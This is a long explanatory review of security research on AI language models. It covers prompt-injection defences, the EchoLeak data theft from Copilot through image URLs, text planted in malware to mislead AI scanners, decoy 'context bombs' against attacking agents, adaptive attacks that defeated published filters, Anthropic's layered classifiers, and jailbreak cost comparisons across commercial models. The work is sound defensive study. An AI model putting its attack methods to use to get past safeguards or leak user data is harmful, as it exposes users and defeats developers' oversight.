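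Models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families separated instructions from data much better with this change. Attack success rates fell in tests of direct and indirect injection, without safety training, and the models remained as useful as before. StruQ, an earlier design, also gives instructions and data separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that StruQ requires retraining, which is difficult for a company that only rents access to someone else's model.

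These results are evidence against the claim that a model can never tell instructions from data. But a model that is told where text came from may still follow instructions in it. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate, but not to zero, and adaptive attacks might raise it again. ASIDE also covers only single exchanges, where the line between instructions and data is clear. An agent may work through dozens of steps, reading tool results and rereading notes it wrote earlier.

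*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that use shared embeddings and have no enforced separation. The proof combines three arguments:

- Shared embeddings do not let the model reliably recover where a piece of text came from.
- Untrusted text enters the calculations that control the output.
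- A finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to express the same request.

The first argument looks weak against ASIDE, which explicitly marks the origin of each token, but the other two still seem to apply. The claimed proof leaves open whether a different architecture could enforce the separation between data and instructions. The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, which are memory errors that let attackers run their own code. Engineers needed decades of partial defences, and eventually new programming languages, to contain them.

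Even if outside text were perfectly labelled, users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions it finds there. For example, an employee might forward a colleague's email and ask the assistant to do what it says. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a finer-grained policy has to identify the new instructions inside the data and then decide whether to follow them. Parameterised queries avoid that decision by never running the data. The NCSC article is therefore the safer basis for planning for systems in use today. ASIDE is a reason to keep working on model design, but it's too early to rely on it.

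### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how these steps work in a commercial product. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Security's account.

Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves relevant material from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attack could expose anything in the model's input at that moment, including retrieved documents, the chat history, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attack did not give the attacker the whole company's files at once. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could read only what the employee could open.

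The attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the hostile email. Aim's researchers wrote a long message with sections on common workplace subjects and repeated the instructions in each, so that many different questions would bring it up. Copilot could not send email, so the planted text had it put the data in the web address of an image, which the employee's browser requested automatically when it displayed the answer. This step also depended on familiar weaknesses in web software. Copilot's link filter missed one way of writing such an address, and the browser's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own system.

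According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made partial fixes in April 2025 and a complete one in May. It published its advisory on 11 June. A copy at exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, lists no action for users and marks it as not exploited. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

So EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as a "real-world" exploit and as weaponised. The advisory doesn't explain how Microsoft ruled out earlier attacks. Microsoft was probably better placed than its customers to look for traces, because the final version of the attack sent its requests through a Microsoft service.

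The known changes mostly closed particular routes. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Neither change lets the model reliably distinguish its user's requests from requests in an email. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The common pattern is a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

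In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another critical flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft had again fixed it and reported no exploitation. Exploiting this one required a user to take some action. The notice calls the flaw command injection but doesn't describe how the commands reached Copilot, so the attack may or may not have involved planted text.

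### Text written for AI security tools

Security teams use language models to inspect suspicious files. Attackers wrote much of the text in these files, so the models process hostile text more often than models used for most office work, such as email assistants, which handle mainly honest mail.

Malware authors have already tried to exploit this. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) cites two findings by other security firms. Check Point reported in 2025 that a piece of malware contained text telling any AI tool inspecting the file that it was harmless. Socket found malicious software packages containing text written to trigger a model's safety refusals and so stop its analysis. Tracebit does not say that either attempt succeeded against a security tool in use.

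The effect of a refusal depends on what the tool does next. If it records a refusal as "nothing found", the malware gets through, but if it passes the file to a human analyst, the trick draws attention to the file. False reassurance can also backfire. In its first round of tests, Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* took malicious snippets of about 1,500 words and added notices claiming that the code was safe. When the claims were excessive, most of the models below the leading tier became more likely to detect the malicious code. Honest programmers rarely leave reassurances for an AI auditor. These early tests did not cover comments scattered through a file, which real attackers sometimes use.

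Attackers could also put instructions in logs, the records that programs keep of events, if they expect a model to read them. They would not need to break into the system first, because logs often include text that outsiders choose, such as the user name in a failed login or the address of a requested web page. A successful injection might make the model leave an intrusion out of its summary or, if the model can block accounts, lock out legitimate users. The Check Point and Socket cases concerned malicious software, so they are not evidence that attackers already do this with logs.

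### Context bombs against attacking agents

Defenders can also plant text to stop an attacking AI agent. Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone reads them. In a test published in July 2026, it added what it calls a context bomb, a short text that triggers the safety guardrails of the agent's model. The agent stops because the model refuses to continue or the company running the model cuts off the session, so the agent doesn't have to obey the text.

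Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources, made it resemble a company's production system and left ten possible attack paths open. Agents running on five models received a low-privilege key and instructions to act as security testers, explore the account and achieve as much as they could without destroying anything. Some runs used the account without decoys, and others added one decoy secret containing a context bomb. Tracebit scored 152 runs across both versions.

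References to dangerous biological topics stopped the two American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most reliably. For the three Chinese models, the researchers used topics that are politically sensitive in China. The table gives one result for each model, though the measures differ between models, followed by averages for all five.

| Model | What the agent achieved | Without decoys | With a context bomb |
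|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| Average | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Average | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

Some agents completed a minor attack before they found the decoy, but none completed any attack path without setting off the canary's alarm.

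The fall in the averages is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the results for individual models are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each version of the account. Zero successes in 15 independent runs would be reasonably consistent with a true success rate as high as 18%. Tracebit also didn't test a decoy containing harmless text, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the context bomb from that of the decoy. It tried many candidate texts and kept the ones that worked, so the results may be somewhat better than a fresh test would show. Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it now offers context bombs in its product.

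The largest uncertainty is how attackers will respond. The agents in the test had no warning of context bombs, and nobody adjusted them after a failure. A prepared attacker might screen retrieved text before the model reads it, or restart a stopped agent and keep it away from the decoy. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* notes that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and predicts that more attackers will run models without them. Tracebit has not tested models with their guardrails removed, and says context bombs will not stop AI attackers completely.

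Defenders also risk stopping their own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect other companies' models and placing them where an agent doing legitimate work is unlikely to look. A troubleshooting agent usually reads only the secret it needs, while an intruder tends to read every secret.

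## How attackers adapt to defences in language models

Developers protect language models with added instructions, extra training, filters and hidden checks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of these kinds and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% for most. The designers of most of the twelve had reported rates near zero. Many defences for image classifiers had failed in the same way between 2017 and 2020. Many of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they have since published the study at the academic conference USENIX Security 2026.

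### How the search works

Every attack in the study repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more texts that might work.
2. Score each text by sending it to the defended system and judging how close the response comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising texts.
4. Update the way of proposing, so that the next texts build on what worked.

The same loop works against very different defences because the attacker can change what the score measures. Against a filter, for example, the score can include the filter's rating of how suspicious the text is. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop with four search methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and human attackers.

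Gradients work less well on text than on images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. The attacker calculates how each token's embedding should change, then has to choose a real token with a similar embedding, which may not have the calculated effect. One well-known gradient attack tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token ending. The researchers used it against only one defence and still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

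Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Here the attacker is itself a language model, which writes a text, sees the defended system's response and the score, and revises the text over five rounds. After 32 sessions on the same target, training updates the attacking model. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the early attempts all failed. Midway through, a few partly worked, and the attacking model quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour. In one case the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score, but the higher score was little evidence about the defence because language models tend to echo repeated text.

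The genetic search keeps a pool of past attempts. At each step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives some of them with their results and writes eight new versions. Another model grades these from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would give the search nothing to improve on until an attack worked. The search also keeps the best attempts of different lengths and styles so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It stops after 800 tries.

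For the human search, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would encounter during a task, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. Together, participants beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the genetic search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those. This comparison favours the crowd, because a success by any participant counted, while the search had only one run at each scenario. Three people each attempted all 29 on their own. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

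### Extra instructions

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages, calendars and files that may contain hostile text. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with different defences added. The static test used one known attack template, and the adaptive test used the genetic search on 80 cases. The number of tries is the median for successful attacks.

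| Defence added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static success rate | Adaptive success rate | Tries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
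| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the text given to the model. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, with instructions for how to treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are designed for injections that draw the model away from what the user wanted. But many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help.

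The 1% success rate that Nasr and colleagues report for static attacks on defences of this kind comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack. The success rate of adaptive attacks also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it was 75% without a defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise these rates too, but did not test this.

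A third defence, RPO, uses optimisation to find an instruction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its designers tuned the instruction against existing jailbreaks, but new ones found through reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

### Training on known attacks

Developers also use adversarial training on language models, as with MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the genetic search reached 96%. The model had been trained on injections built from templates, in settings without tools, so neither the agent tasks nor the new attacks closely resembled its training data.

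Two other trained defences did no better. StruQ, the design with separate channels, failed in every case the researchers tried, mostly because the attacking model learned to write text that looked like instructions from the system's developer. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also failed every time.

Training may still help a language model resist attacks, despite these failures. All three defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance, whereas the adversarial training that remained effective for image models kept generating new attacks against the current model.

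### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is easy to add because the developer doesn't have to change the main model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Google's Model Armor does a similar job, but its design is not public. In the adaptive tests, the attacker could see the filter's decision and its confidence score. The table shows attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three filters.

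The successful attack texts often looked like routine office notes, so a filter that blocks them will also block legitimate ones. Gemini completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter, but already only 39% with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore resists attacks better partly because it blocks far more text of all kinds.

A filter that catches an attack may also stop the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard on a small model under five static attacks. PromptGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 33% to 10%, but the share of user tasks that the agent finished under attack also fell, from 44% to 26%. When PromptGuard finds something suspicious, it discards the whole document, including any information the user needed.

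Some filters read the main model's internal states rather than its text. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these filters with full knowledge of how they worked. They searched for a text that minimised a weighted sum of two penalties, one for failing to get a harmful answer and one for looking suspicious to the filter. Against a filter called HiddenDetect, the texts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, two older open-weight models.

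Zhang and colleagues also propose a filter that tracks how a request's internal representation changes from one layer of the model to the next. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks in their adaptive test, but it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary requests, which would be far too many for a popular chatbot. Nobody outside the team may yet have tried hard to break it.

### Hidden checks

Other defences rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret word to repeat, followed by the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it, so the system rejects the text. The reinforcement-learning attack found texts that passed this check but still made the model do the wrong job, such as sorting spam when the user had asked whether a message was positive or negative. The model did the attacker's task correctly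 more than 80% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The genetic search reached 76% without any information about MELON, because some of its texts happened to trigger the action only in the normal run. When the researchers described MELON to the model writing the attacks, the model soon produced texts designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy is therefore useful while it lasts, but it stopped only about one in five of the attacks that an informed attacker could have carried out.

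### What the tests leave open

Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a lot of computing power, but the genetic search seldom needed much. Among successful attacks, the median number of tries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. They are more generous in assuming that the attacker can see the result of each try. Someone who emails hostile text to a stranger's assistant usually sees nothing unless the attack works. The attacker may practise on their own account with the same product, but the victim's mail, settings and tools will differ.

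The success rates also can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers followed each designer's own test where they could, and a jailbreak rate for one defence measures something different from an injection rate for another. They mostly tested defences one at a time, but they paired MetaSecAlign with several others, and the adaptive success rate ranged from 64% with PIGuard to 99% with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. They report that attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but give no success rates for those combinations. They left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, since those restrict what the agent can do and would have blocked most of the chosen attacks automatically.

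Other teams have reached similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed eight defences for agents, with success rates consistently above 50%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive language model on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret whose wording the developer knows in advance, but it is less reliable at detecting a harmful action that looks like an ordinary one.

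The skill needed to adapt an attack is also becoming easier to obtain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports an experiment in which AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, read the code of three defences, identified their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Two of the defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a hidden check. If an assistant can find that check by reading the code, designers who publish their code should assume that attackers know it.

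### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

Static collections of attacks go out of date, so many developers now generate their own. They run an automated attacker against their model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. He et al. found that a stronger attacker may not supply better training material.

Researchers compared two attack tools, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), which both use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. Each tool attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 different tasks. The most successful of these attacks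 hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

The likely explanation is that the attacking model repeats itself. Once it finds a trick that works, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The defended model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks.

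The sample is so small that, if the two collections were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 against 11 about one time in ten. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups, but in the three added set-ups the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40, in one case in its favour. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The safest reading is that collecting more attacks did not reliably help, rather than that it did harm.

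PIPETTE, a tool built by He and colleagues, sorts attacks by the trick they use and gives an extra reward for a new trick. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, the most of the three tools, and the model trained on them with the same method was hijacked on only 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection can therefore train a good defence if it covers enough different tricks.

The complete system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. After training, adaptive attacks on three models succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. Before training, one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, had been hijacked in 92.5% of the tasks. The trained models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, and in some cases slightly more.

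These figures are promising, but the attackers were weaker than those in the earlier tests. They used models with only 4 billion parameters, made about 250 tries per task and had no instructions on how PIPETTE works. With this weaker attacker, the same genetic method succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The models and tasks also differed, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. Still, without tests against a stronger attacker, PIPETTE's 10% can't be treated as a ceiling.

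### The arithmetic of layers

If every filter lets some attacks through, a developer can put several in a row. Suppose that three filters each pass 10% of attacks, that their errors are independent, and that an attack must pass all three. The chance for a single try is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so an attacker who learns nothing from failures needs about 1,000 tries on average. A fourth such filter would raise this to 10,000.

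Now suppose that the attacker can see which filter blocked each try. They can work on the first filter until they have a text that passes it, keep the part that works, and move on to the next. Each filter takes about 10 tries, so the total is

10 + 10 + 10 = 30

A fourth filter would then add only 10 more. This assumes that the attacker can solve one layer without spoiling the solution to another, which won't always be true. But the example shows how much of the value of layers depends on withholding information from the attacker.

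Operators therefore limit feedback. They can return the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, withhold confidence scores, and close accounts that trigger too many alarms. If the operator in this example closes an account after 20 tries, a blind attacker has about a 2% chance of getting through in time, compared with about 32% for an attacker who can solve the layers one by one. Attackers who can easily open new accounts will get round this limit, so the limit works best alongside identity checks or payment.

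Publishing a filter weakens this protection. In late October 2025, OpenAI released two publicly downloadable filter models. An attacker with a copy can test texts in private, where the operator can't see the failures. An attacker who has downloaded one of the three filters in the example can discard every text it would catch, and then needs only about 100 live tries to pass the other two. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) accepted that the release would help attackers. Some still thought it worthwhile, because outside researchers could find and repair weaknesses and determined attackers would probably succeed without it.

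The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. If a text that passes the first filter has a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and even a blind attacker needs only about 40 tries. A developer therefore gains more from adding a filter that makes different mistakes than from adding another copy of one that already works well.

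### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a layered filter in commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses a language model to generate many examples from it for training two filters. One screens the user's request, and the other screens the answer as the main model produces it. If the company changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

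*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the classifiers refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the main model to reassemble. They could also have the model answer in coded language that a filter checking only the answer could not easily interpret.

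Both tricks work because one filter reads only the request and the other reads only the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the company added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

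In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe. The main model already calculates large sets of internal values as it writes. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, which takes almost no computation compared with running another language model. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate filter made less similar errors than two separate filters did, and that together they caught more attacks than either alone.

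Anthropic tested each version by paying outside participants to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the answers it got were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Running cost, compared with the earlier filters | Requests refused in ordinary traffic |
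|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. If the earlier filters in the table added about 23% to the computation needed, as the first published version did, the latest version adds less than 1%. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, including any it was right to refuse, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%. Most of the improvement on the original 0.38% came before this version, since the earlier filters in the table already refused only 0.073%.

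The evidence for better security is weaker. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the latest version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier filters' rate, that many attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person also resemble each other, which makes the comparison less certain. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

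These results look much better than the 71% to 94% success rates against the filters on AgentDojo, but attackers faced very different tasks in the two tests. Anthropic's filters guard a narrow subject and can block a harmful answer when it appears, whereas an injection filter has to spot a hostile request among legitimate ones on any subject. Anthropic's participants also needed one method that worked on most of eight questions, while an injection only had to work on one task. The AgentDojo attackers could see the filter's confidence score as well.

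Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws the less reassuring conclusion in its title from 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in actual use. Developers therefore shouldn't count on a successful jailbreak producing poor answers.

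## Switching between models

Anthropic's filters protect only Anthropic's models, so an attacker who can't get past them may still get help from a model with weaker safeguards. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an attack on one model and uses it on another. In substitution, the attacker takes a refused request to a model that will answer it. In combination, the attacker divides a task between models so that none receives a request it would refuse. Of the three, only a transfer attack has to defeat the target model's safeguards.

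### Attacks that carry over

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial model can download an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can run and alter. The attacker uses the downloaded model's gradients to tune an input until it works on that model, then sends the input to the commercial one. Biggio and colleagues proposed an early version of this method, using a substitute model to attack PDF detectors. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) cites later studies that tuned jailbreaks on open-weight language models and transferred them to closed ones.

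The simple linear classifier described earlier shows why an attack can carry over. It had 1,000 inputs, and changing each by 0.01 in the worst direction shifted its score by 5. Suppose that all its weights are 0.5 in size, and that a second classifier has weights of the same size, but only a share *q* of them have the same sign as in the first. Each input with a matching sign pushes the second score the way the attacker wants, and each of the others pushes it back. The shift in the second score is therefore

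5 × (2*q* − 1)

An image that the second classifier labels correctly with 92% confidence needs a shift of about 2.5 before the label changes. If 90% of the signs match, the shift is 4 and the attack succeeds easily. If 75% match, the shift is 2.5, which is barely enough. If only half match, as expected for unrelated weights, the attack does nothing. Attackers can improve their chances by tuning an input on several models at once. The quirks of each model partly cancel out, so the input depends more on weaknesses that the models share.

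Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, which would explain why so many altered images fool more than one network. Language models are also similar, because developers train them on overlapping text and teach them to refuse in similar ways.

An attack fails to transfer when the target differs from the practice model in a way that affects the attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do badly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they kept the tricks and wrote new text around them. Some of these tricks raised success rates on both of the weaker models tested and in every subject, while others had mixed effects.

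A commercial product may also have defences that the practice model lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can interrupt an answer. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. An attacker practising on another company's model has no equivalent classifiers to test an attack against.

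### Taking the request elsewhere

Substitution needs less skill than transfer, and how well it works depends on how unevenly companies protect their models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured this in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request alone. The rest supported them, for instance through false claims of authority, encoded text or follow-up messages.

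The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, using the same 1,500 static attacks against each model. The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, and cyberattacks. Testing went through three stages, separately for each model and subject:

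1. Each attack tried eight requests and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors tried 24 different requests and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks tried all 72 requests in the subject. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
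|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about one random attack in 16 was a universal jailbreak. For the two models with no successes, the true share could still be as high as about one in 330 (0.3%), because a search of 1,000 attacks could miss something that rare. The $14,200 is therefore a lower limit on the cost of continuing this search, and an attacker with a better method might pay less. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

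FAR.AI claims in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary of the results, that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested. The full study doesn't support this, because it counts an attack as universal if it works in at least one subject, and the randomly found attacks tended to work in only one. None of the expert-chosen attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Cyberattacks were the cheapest subject, at $24.

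Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between models. The researchers checked their automatic graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The security company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

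Switching to an older version of a model helps an attacker only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But the expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. For the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

### GPT-5.6 and better-informed attackers

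The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, the family that includes Sol. OpenAI reports that the institute succeeded in every round of testing on cyberattacks, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

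OpenAI gave the institute's testers information that ordinary attackers don't have. They could read the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforce, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the labels the classifiers assigned to each attempt. This feedback let them work on one layer at a time, as in the earlier example with three filters. An outsider without it would probably need much longer.

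FAR.AI's result of zero is compatible with the institute's repeated successes because the institute adapted its attacks, while FAR.AI used fixed ones. The institute also worked with OpenAI before the launch and reported specific jailbreaks, which OpenAI had tried to block by the time the model launched. FAR.AI tested the model after that, in the week of 13 July. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

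The same pattern had appeared with GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI found none on that model either when it used fixed attacks.

Searching for jailbreaks without a shortcut can be expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a common AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 even at $1 an hour. It tested the best jailbreak it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as without the jailbreak. It solved 10.0% with the original safeguards on and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result applies only to that attack, which OpenAI had specifically tried to stop.

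Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, but that the effort required varied greatly. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Those improvements matter less if an attacker can switch to a different model.

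### Which model is good enough

An attacker doesn't need the most capable model, only one that can do the task. The cost of getting help is therefore

the minimum, over all adequate models, of (cost of getting past the safeguards + cost of using the model)

If all four models in FAR.AI's table can do a task, an attacker using FAR.AI's search can break the weakest, Grok 4.5, for $58. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't change that figure. If SpaceXAI fixed Grok 4.5, the cost would rise to $278, and if Google then fixed Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would rise above $14,200. If only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do the task, the cost is above $14,200 even without those fixes.

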